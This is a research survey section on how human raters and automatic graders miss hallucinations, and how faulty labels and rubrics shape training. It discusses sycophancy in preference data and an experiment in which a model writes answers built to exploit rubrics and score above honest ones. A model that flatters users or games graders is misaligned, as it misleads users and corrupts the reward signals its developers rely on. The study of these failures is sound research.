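The workers rated the assertive texts as the most accurate and the cautious texts as the least accurate, while the researchers found the opposite. The workers' error is therefore systematic. The cautious texts were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

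Each percentage in the last column is based on about 60 texts (300 examples across five styles), so the researchers' ranking of the styles is uncertain. The gap between the two groups is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Technical vocabulary, which the experiment also varied, had no clear effect on how many factual errors workers marked.

Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68). It is unclear whether assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may sound more confident.

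### How many errors raters miss

More recent studies confirm that raters miss most errors in long answers, and find that professional knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, including 140 in which a model had been told to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers read the answers section by section, and GPT-5 separately flagged possible errors. Where the readers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, general practitioners and professional fact-checkers then judged the section.

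A single first reader found only about 20% of the errors in the resulting reference labels. Most of the errors that readers did mark were real, with the doctors upholding 87% of the marks and the fact-checkers 75%. Of the 1,741 sections with a claim and at least two readers, only six had an error that every reader marked.

The 20% may be somewhat too low. The second judges saw comments from the readers and GPT-5, and in 8% of the doctors' judgments, those comments led the doctors to change "no error" to an error. The second judges also counted some faults, such as wrong citations, that the first readers weren't told to check. But the doctors found a major error in 35% of cases before seeing any comments, so the first readers weren't missing only minor errors.

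Raters' overall impressions of an answer were a poor guide to its errors, which is worrying for RLHF because comparisons rely on those impressions. The correlation between an answer's overall accuracy rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

Checks of older datasets have found similar gaps. Cecil and Freedman had doctors review 65 sections of another medical dataset that GPT-5 had flagged but the original annotators had passed. The doctors found errors in 78% of these sections. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reused human explanations of errors in summaries and found that the explanations often left errors out.

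Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found hallucinations that all the expert raters had missed. In the SummEval dataset, a summary counts as faithful only if three experts all give it full marks for consistency with the source. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reported a hallucination in 34 of the reviewed summaries that had passed this test. Two of the researchers reread these summaries and agreed with the models on all 34. They saw the models' explanations but none from the experts, so this result probably overstates how often the experts were wrong. Still, no method of combining the three ratings could have caught an error that none of the experts saw.

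### Agreeable answers

Raters may also favor a false answer because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. (Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a mistake.) The researchers used GPT-4 to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choice.

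No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Responses that GPT-4 judged truthful were also more likely to be preferred. The data therefore favor both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested human raters on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly with the user. Five workers judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

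Two figures from this experiment describe the preference model used to train Claude 2, not people. The model preferred the agreeable answer to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model still chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure may reflect the bare correction's lack of content as much as a preference for agreement.

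The test was also hard because the researchers used another preference model to pick each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts. But the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so users rating answers to their own questions might do worse.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So raters don't reward flattery in every case, and the risk that they will is concentrated in questions where the user is wrong and the rater can't tell.

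### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey on rater disagreement, traces it to the material, the task and the raters, and separates systematic from random variation. Researchers have measured four causes of disagreement about hallucinations: missing knowledge, too little time or effort, unclear definitions, and real differences in taste.

The doctors in Cecil and Freedman's study said they needed to do research for 12% of their judgments, and the fact-checkers for 35%. Among the first readers, the medical professionals found fewer errors than the students and AI researchers, possibly because only the students and AI researchers were asked to find at least one source. Looking things up may help more than expertise, but the study wasn't designed to separate the two.

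**Time and effort.** Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid £0.60 for each pair of texts. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes checking two texts for every kind of error. Long documents are even harder to check in the time available. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on ratings of summaries with long inputs. Despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing, only 24% of workers passed an attention check that was meant to be easy.

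Training helps, but not enough to make a single annotator reliable. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators at Amazon in two rounds to check answers against documents as long as 94,000 characters. Individually, the annotators were about 77% accurate, and the researchers attribute the errors partly to the length of the documents.

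Raters sometimes disagree about what counts as a supported claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article saying that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan who knows that the jacket is the winner's prize considers the claim supported, while another rater does not.

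Ding and colleagues separately labeled sentences that the document supports only with outside knowledge. On average, about 9% of the sentences in model-written summaries got this label, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plain hallucinations. Counting the labeled sentences as hallucinations can therefore more than double a measured hallucination rate.

*FaithBench* (2024) is a set of hallucinations in summaries. Its annotators could label an unsupported passage "unwanted", "benign" (readers would accept it) or "questionable" (people might disagree about it). Their agreement was 0.75 on the clear cases, but including the borderline labels lowered it to 0.58.

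Raters can agree very closely when they have a verified answer to compare with. Two annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* worked this way, as did the experts and reviewers of *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers. The table compares their results with those for harder questions, including those from a preference study by Zhang and colleagues, discussed next.

| What raters had to decide | Dataset | Agreement |
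|---|---|---|
| Is the answer a hallucination, given a verified reference? | *Halluscoring 2026* | kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Does the answer contain a factual error? | *HalluTruthQA-4K* | kappa 0.92 |
| What detailed type of error is it? | *HalluTruthQA-4K* | kappa 0.80 |
| Is the answer a hallucination under a written protocol? | Valjakka and colleagues | kappa 0.81 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | MultiPref; HelpSteer2 | kappa 0.27; 0.39 |
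| Does this section of a medical answer contain an error? | Cecil and Freedman | alpha 0.15 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Kappa and alpha fall when errors are rare, which is much of the reason the last figure is low. The medical readers gave the same verdict 85% of the time, and their counts would give an AC1 of about 0.81. The reviewers for *HalluTruthQA-4K* worked from records the experts had already labeled, which may have raised their agreement. Even so, the pattern fits the other evidence that people agree much more when the facts have already been established for them than when they have to find them themselves.

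Most disagreements about which answer is better are about taste rather than truth. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, MultiPref with 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 with 12,000. When pairs that everyone rated as tied or only slightly different are left out, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

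The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the reasons, allowing more than one per pair. Preferences about length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors, including hallucinations, to 14% and 24%. The researchers had no separate category for hedging, and disputes over whether a model should decline a request because it lacked the ability to fulfill it made up only 4% in each dataset.

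Hallucination may be a bigger problem for preference data than these figures suggest. False claims that every rater overlooks cause no disagreement, so a study of disagreements doesn't count them.

### What to do with a split vote

Suppose five people read the Marie Curie biography and two mark the invented wedding year. A majority vote would label the biography error-free. Averaging would give it an error score of 0.4, so training could still apply a mild penalty. A strict rule, under which any mark counts, would label it false. An expert adjudicator would also label it false, but only after checking the year.

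If each reader independently catches 21% of errors, the rate in the medical study, the voting calculation from the previous section shows that a majority vote of three would catch only 11%. Counting every error marked by at least one reader would catch 51%. This would also include every reader's false alarms, but the second judges upheld most of the first readers' marks, so a possible factual error is worth checking even if only one reader marks it. Hosking and colleagues used the most common answer for their error marks, which may partly explain why their workers appeared to miss so much.

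Chen and colleagues first had two people label each sentence. They added two more if the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. They then removed weak annotators with the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from their agreement with others. A method like this can misclassify someone who is unusually good at spotting errors as unusually bad. Finally, they gave each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences had received.

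When two of the trained annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If each was right 77% of the time and their errors were independent and symmetric between two labels, the figure would be 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or about 92%. With four labels it should be higher still. The annotators probably made some of the same errors, though the difference is small.

Expert adjudication works best when there is evidence that can settle the question, but adjudicators can still disagree. On sections that two people adjudicated, Cecil and Freedman's doctors gave the same verdict 81% of the time and their fact-checkers 67%. Adjudication is also less independent when the adjudicator supplied the original label, as in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, where disputed cases went back to the expert in charge of that subject.

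Modeling the spread of ratings means predicting how much raters will disagree as well as what they prefer on average. Two answers can both average 3 out of 5, one because every rater gave it a 3 and the other because half gave it a 1 and half gave it a 5. An ordinary preference model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent this difference. Zhang and colleagues found that when raters disagreed about which of two answers was better, such models still favored one of them about as strongly as they favored the better answer when raters agreed.

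Their alternative gives each answer a mean and a variance, and trains on every rater's choice. They measured how often a model ranked a disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one, where guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the standard model trained on majority votes scored 0.46 and the new one scored 0.62. Both predicted preferences with 66% accuracy. However, 0.62 is still a weak signal, and it doesn't show whether people disagree about a false date or about bullet points.

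Disagreement among raters is therefore worth keeping when they understood the answer but want different things, because a majority vote would train the model to ignore a large minority. It is also worth keeping when a definition is unclear, because it shows which rule needs rewriting. Disagreement over a checkable fact is mainly a reason to check it, and once someone has established the fact, the votes no longer matter.

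### From labels to models

Errors in labels don't carry over proportionally to a trained model. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest. This selection lowered two of their three measures of sycophancy, even though the preference model's training data rewarded agreement. But some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

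Chen and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels on a hallucination detector. They changed 15% of the training labels, either at random or by substituting the verdicts of annotators who had disagreed with the final label. In both cases, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Realistic human errors were therefore not clearly more harmful than random ones. Training a chatbot is a more complicated case because, unlike a detector, it produces the answers being rated and can shift toward the kinds that raters misjudge.

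Hosking and colleagues had only indirect evidence that training on human feedback makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in much more than their use of human feedback.

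## Audits of automatic graders

An automatic grader can score every answer a model writes during training, which human raters can't, but this only helps if the scores are accurate. Valjakka and colleagues tested graders on short factual questions. They had three small open models each answer 300 questions from three public datasets, which gave 900 question-answer pairs. One annotator labeled all 900 for factual correctness, starting from the reference answer and searching the web where the reference didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of them. The two annotators agreed on 90% of those labels, with a kappa of 0.808.

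Seven language models then graded the same answers under three prompts. The first prompt instructed the grader to judge faithfulness to the reference answer without using outside knowledge. The second instructed it to judge factual correctness and not to treat a detail as contradicted just because the reference omits it. The third added rules for unusual cases and made little further difference.

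### The wording of the criterion

Switching from the first prompt to the second raised GPT-5.4's kappa with the annotator from 0.306 to 0.779 when it graded Llama-3-8B's answers. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.712 to 0.764. The table shows how false alarms and misses changed, with percentages calculated from the paper's error counts. A false alarm is an acceptable answer that the grader labels a hallucination, and a miss is a hallucination that the grader accepts. (Valjakka and colleagues call false alarms "false positives", while Gupta and Joshi use that term for wrong answers that a grader accepts.)

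| Grader | Answers from | Criterion | False alarms | Misses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | Supported by the reference | 66% | 1% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Llama-3-8B | Factually correct | 12% | 10% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | Supported by the reference | 16% | 12% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama-3-8B | Factually correct | 10% | 13% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | Supported by the reference | 98% | 0% | 0.02 |
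| GPT-5.4 | Mistral-7B | Factually correct | 27% | 11% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Supported by the reference | 44% | 28% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Factually correct | 1% | 76% | 0.22 |

The second prompt was also longer and more structured than the first, so the researchers tested wording and structure separately with GPT-5-mini. Giving the faithfulness criterion the second prompt's structure didn't help, and shortening the factual criterion didn't hurt. When they removed the extra details from answers and regraded those answers under the first prompt, the false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true extra details probably caused more than half of the false alarms.

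GPT-5.4 followed the first prompt's instruction to treat unsupported claims as hallucinations, so this evidence does not show that it is a bad grader. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instruction more loosely, which happened to bring its labels closer to the annotator's. GPT-5.4's more literal approach might be better for a lawyer who wants a summary of one contract.

With the factual criterion, the best graders came close to human agreement on two of the three sets of answers. Their kappas of 0.76 to 0.78 on answers from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B are within the uncertainty around the human figure (0.73 to 0.88). On Mistral-7B's longer answers, no grader exceeded 0.71. All of these figures depend on one annotator's labels, some of which were wrong.

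Llama-3-8B is the exception to the general improvement. It passed a simple test of whether it understood the factual criterion, but it missed most hallucinations in real answers. It probably didn't know enough to recognize false details, since the graders could use only the question, the reference and their own knowledge.

### What false alarms and misses would teach

If a developer used these verdicts as a reward, a model would get +1 for an answer the grader accepts, −1 for one it flags, and 0 for "I don't know". Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 66% of Llama-3-8B's acceptable answers, so the average reward for an acceptable answer would be 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32. A model that knew the answer would score higher by abstaining than by answering in its usual style, and higher still by answering only "Paris", which leaves the grader nothing to flag. Training with a grader that has many false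 alarms therefore teaches a model to say less, even when the omitted details are true.

Llama-3-8B's verdicts on Mistral-7B's answers would have the opposite effect. Under the factual criterion, Llama-3-8B passed 76% of the hallucinations, so a false answer would earn 0.76 − 0.24 = +0.52 on average, and the model would learn to guess at everything. Grader errors multiply the reward gap between right and wrong answers by a factor that Gupta and Joshi call J. This factor is about 0.22 here and only 0.02 for GPT-5.4 on Mistral-7B's answers under the first prompt. The rewards would carry little information about truth in either case, but GPT-5.4's would teach the model to stay silent rather than guess.

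Simpler automatic scorers also flag acceptable answers and miss hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues tested an older type of model that decides whether one text logically follows from another. At its standard setting, it flagged 155 of Llama-3-8B's 166 acceptable answers. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, missed 83 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinations even with the best possible cutoff. Many published tests of hallucination detectors use labels from scorers like these as ground truth.

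### Claim checking from FActScore to SAFE

A long answer mixes true and false claims, so one verdict for the whole answer loses a lot of information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the claim-by-claim method that most later checkers build on. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into short statements, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then marked each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. A biography's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports, so irrelevant statements lower it too. A system's score is the average across its biographies, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58%.

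Two annotators labeling the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Each biography contained 26 to 41 statements on average and cost about $4 to check. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each statement and asks a language model whether the statement is true.

Giving ChatGPT passages brought its estimate of InstructGPT's score much closer to the human annotators' 42.5%. It estimated 82% when judging the statements from memory and 48% with the passages. Without evidence, a grader may mark statements as true by default.

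The paper's best-known result is that the automatic checker's average score for a system was within 2 percentage points of the human average. No single version of the checker achieved this for all three systems. The version that was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering.

An accurate average can also hide many wrong verdicts. If 60 of 100 statements are true, and a checker rejects 15 true ones and accepts 15 false ones, it correctly estimates that 60 are true although 30 of its verdicts are wrong. In this audit, ChatGPT judged individual statements better than the other checker, but it mostly erred by labeling unsupported statements "supported". The other checker's errors were more balanced, so they canceled out. That checker can therefore be used to rank systems, but a training reward has to be right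 about individual answers.

FActScore also measures faithfulness to Wikipedia rather than truth. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements and found that 7 were labeled unsupported because the relevant page didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if true. Annotators had labeled another 3 unsupported by mistake.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one and judges whether the results support it. According to The Decoder, SAFE gave the same rating as human annotators for 72% of the facts. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

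These figures led to claims that SAFE was "superhuman". VentureBeat reported that the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected because the comparison was with crowd workers, not expert fact-checkers. The check of 100 disputed cases also could not detect any plausible falsehood that both SAFE and the annotators had accepted.

### How many unsupported claims get through

Later checkers have fixed some of these problems. *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice. It also measures coverage, which FActScore did not, by comparing the number of supported claims with the median for answers in the same domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the method, with GPT-5 as the checker. When three annotators checked 50 claims against the same search results, they all agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

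More recent work has concentrated on efficiency and on the errors that matter most for hallucination. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to group related claims, search only when confidence was low and reuse what they found. The researchers then measured how often each checker accepted a claim that human annotators had marked as unsupported.

| Checker | Average searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
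|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 42% |
| VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore | 16 | 36% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 36% |

SAFE's result is hard to reconcile with its reputation. Zheng and colleagues had an interest in their own method, EAVer, doing well, and they tested SAFE on different answers from those in the original comparison. But EAVer's miss rate is also concerning, and on the paper's other test set it accepted 42% of unsupported claims, while VeriFastScore accepted 38%.

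The earlier illustration of rubric scores used a scorer that detects 80% of false claims. None of these checkers detects nearly that many. If SAFE accepts 66% of false claims and never rejects a true one, a claim with a 40% chance of being true passes with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.66, or about 80%, compared with 52% in that illustration.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before checking starts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *ElementCheck* that the claims can lose context or drift from the original sentence's meaning. Their system checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones. The problem may be small for straightforward prose, though. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 automatically extracted claims. They found that one misrepresented the answer and that the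 software had missed three other claims. They looked at only 15 answers, so harder texts could well give worse results.

### Physicians and the grader on HealthBench

The largest public comparison of a rubric grader with experts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Physicians decided whether answers met each of 34 criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded the same answers. Its macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians themselves.

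*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed the 60,896 physician verdicts. Most of the 29,511 cases had two graders, and the physicians split on 22.5% of all cases. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, so two who chose at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Pairs of physicians actually disagreed in about 22%, which corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.38, so matching physicians on this test is a modest achievement.

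Differences in strictness between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and a physician's specialty had no detectable effect. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases would therefore help somewhat, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions about Chinese medical answers and also found uneven agreement.

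Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a grader detects hallucination, because most rubric items concern other things. A worked example in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, includes the criterion "Fabricates additional clinical information", worth −8 points. The grader receives the conversation and this criterion, but no source for checking the medical facts. It has to detect fabrication from memory, as ChatGPT did in the weakest version of FActScore.

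A small audit suggests that automatic graders are poor at detecting factual errors and hallucinations. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, had a clinician review 60 items of medical training data. Two language models used as judges found only 3 of the 6 factual errors and 1 of the 4 hallucinations. With so few errors, the true detection rates could be much higher or lower.

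The choice of grader can also change scores considerably. On HealthBench's criteria with the strongest physician agreement, the original paper reported an error rate of 8% for OpenAI's o1. Inspect Evals used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as grader and got 20%. Its run covered only 250 conversations and may have differed in other ways, so the grader may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who changes graders halfway through a project can't assume the scores remain comparable.

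### Good and bad rubrics

A grader's accuracy also depends on the rubric it receives. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this with pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. They trained two small models to pick the better answer and gave them rubrics written by the underlying base models. They had GPT-5 rate the rubrics for quality and chose 300 pairs with at least one good rubric and one bad one.

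| Rubric given to the grader | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with a bad rubric one grader did worse than chance and the other performed at chance. An average rubric made almost no difference. The graders followed the rubrics, including the misleading ones.

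The gap between good and bad rubrics is probably exaggerated, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on whether it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, which is close to what the experiment then measured. The pairs also tested general answer quality, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for false claims. Still, a longer or more detailed rubric is clearly not a safe default. Kawabata and Sugawara respond by training the grader to decide first whether a rubric is trustworthy, and to ignore it if it isn't.

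*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the rubric instead. Its software drafts several rubrics and tests each criterion on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It then removes criteria that the weaker model passes noticeably more often than the stronger one, as well as criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. The resulting scores matched those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores.

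The first filter could remove criteria that detect hallucination. If a stronger model writes longer answers with more invented details, the criterion "makes no unsupported claims" would favor the weaker model, and the software would discard that criterion as misleading. Tkachenko and colleagues measured general quality, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

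*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested whether machine-written rubrics reward claims that the available evidence doesn't support. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they can't justify. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that no probability can be derived from them.

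Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave 20 of 100 points for stating 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant no effect, and another 15 for avoiding any hedging. An answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

To measure how common this is, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well, and a smaller Claude model scored that answer alongside an honest one. A checker compared the designed answer with a hidden list of permitted and prohibited claims. A rubric failed if the designed answer violated the list and still scored at least as high as the honest answer.

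On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On a set of 45 tasks that at least two of three reference models had failed, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics written from the hidden lists never failed on those 45 tasks. This suggests that good rubrics are possible for such questions, but the test was easy to pass because the checker used the same lists.

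Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful handling of the evidence only reduced the failure rate on the 45 hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Chance also had a large effect on whether a rubric failed. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each task, 27 of the 45 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that didn't.

The measured rate depended even more on the final checker. The researchers took 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, kept the answers and scores fixed, and changed only the model that decided whether an answer broke the list. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three used the same written list, so precise criteria didn't remove the need for interpretation. Opus 5 was also the checker for the lower rates reported for the 150 tasks, and a different checker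 might have more than doubled them.

These rates come from deliberate attacks by a model that can read the rubric. A model in training usually can't read it, but it can discover by trial and error what earns points.

### Consistency and validity

Consistency, the usual argument for automatic criteria, is useful but doesn't guarantee validity, which is whether a verdict measures what the developer wanted. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers as hallucinations, and its kappa with the human annotator was 0.02. It would presumably give almost identical labels if it graded the answers again, so it would score very highly on a test of consistency.

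An error in a fixed criterion recurs every time the criterion is applied, so grading an answer five times and taking the majority removes only random error. Adding other graders may not help much either. In the checker comparison, both other models also flagged the 15 answers that Opus 5 flagged, but all three relied on the same lists. Qin and colleagues found omissions and a wrong attribution when they audited the material.

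One advantage of a repeated error is that a single correction can remove it everywhere. Changing the definition of a hallucination cut GPT-5.4's false alarms on Llama-3-8B's answers from 110 to 20, which would be hard to achieve by giving a crowd of raters a new instruction. But someone has to find the error first, and Valjakka and colleagues recommend comparing a grader's labels with a small set of human labels made under the intended criterion. Using the intended criterion is essential because annotators who had applied the faithfulness criterion might have confirmed GPT-5.4's labels.

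An audit can be small. With 100 known hallucinations, a developer can estimate a grader's 20% miss rate to within about 8 percentage points. The answers should come from the model being trained, and the developer should repeat the audit as training changes them.

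## Training experiments with human feedback

Raters miss many false claims, but the ones they catch might still be enough to improve a model. Researchers test this by training a model on the raters' judgments and checking its answers before and after. The early results looked good, partly because of the baseline researchers chose.

### InstructGPT and its two baselines

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, the model they had started from (21% versus 41%). They tested tasks such as summarizing, in which an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, so the rates measure faithfulness to that text rather than truth.

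GPT-3 is an easy model to beat because it had only learned to continue text. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT was trained in two further stages. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to imitate answers that labelers had written, and reinforcement learning then trained it to raise a preference model's score. The table separates the two stages.

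| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content when working from a supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| True answers on TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Answers on TruthfulQA that are both true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's announcement and combines results from several model sizes. The paper's figure for the finished model is 21%. The other rows come from the paper and describe the largest models.

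Imitation alone reduced invented content to 7.8%. Reinforcement learning, which used human comparisons, then more than doubled that rate. Human feedback therefore appears to help when the final model is compared with GPT-3, but to hurt when it is compared with the same model before reinforcement learning.

By contrast, reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. This share also rose for the largest model under the two other prompts that Ouyang and colleagues tried.

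One possible reason for the conflict is low coverage. On TruthfulQA, nearly half of the model's true answers after imitation were uninformative, so low coverage may partly explain the 7.8%. This is a guess, because the summarizing figures don't include a measure of coverage. Another possible reason is that labelers put helpfulness before truthfulness when they compared answers for training, and a fuller answer often seems more helpful.

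Instructions to labelers seem to affect how models handle uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. It answered a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating by attributing several theories to unnamed experts. The researchers suspect that their training data contained too few questions with false premises.

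John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who co-wrote the paper, thought the form of the feedback was part of the problem. As The Decoder reported, a reward based on rankings predicts which answer people will prefer but gives little indication of how much more correct that answer is.

### Marking the false sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether more specific feedback works better. T5-large, a small language model from Google, received questions with passages containing the necessary information. The model first learned from 1,000 written answers and then answered the remaining questions.

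Crowd workers marked the parts of each answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and the parts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted missing information. In a separate task, workers from the same group compared four answers to each question, two at a time. Both tasks took about six minutes and paid $1.65 per question, so the experiment compares the two kinds of feedback at equal cost.

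Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on annotators' error marks, one for each type of error, using about 2,800 questions. The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input and evaluates each sentence separately. During reinforcement learning, each sentence it accepts receives a reward of +0.5, and each sentence it rejects receives −0.5. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, gives a single reward at the end of the answer.

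The factuality model rejected 25.1% of the original model's sentences. This fell to 21.9% after training on comparisons and to 18.4% after training on marks. This comparison is biased toward training on marks, because the same factuality model was used as a reward model in that training. But training on marks also gave the most factual answers when workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions.

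The model trained on marks didn't improve by leaving out information. Workers judged its answers more complete than those of the model trained on comparisons in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest.

Training also increased hallucination in one version of the experiment. When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward and kept the other two, the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted fell from 73.5% before reinforcement learning to 64.0%. With all three rewards, it rose to 82.5%. The relevance reward favors direct answers, and without the factuality reward, the model learned to answer directly without drawing on the passages. Something similar may have happened to InstructGPT if its preference model mostly rewarded helpfulness.

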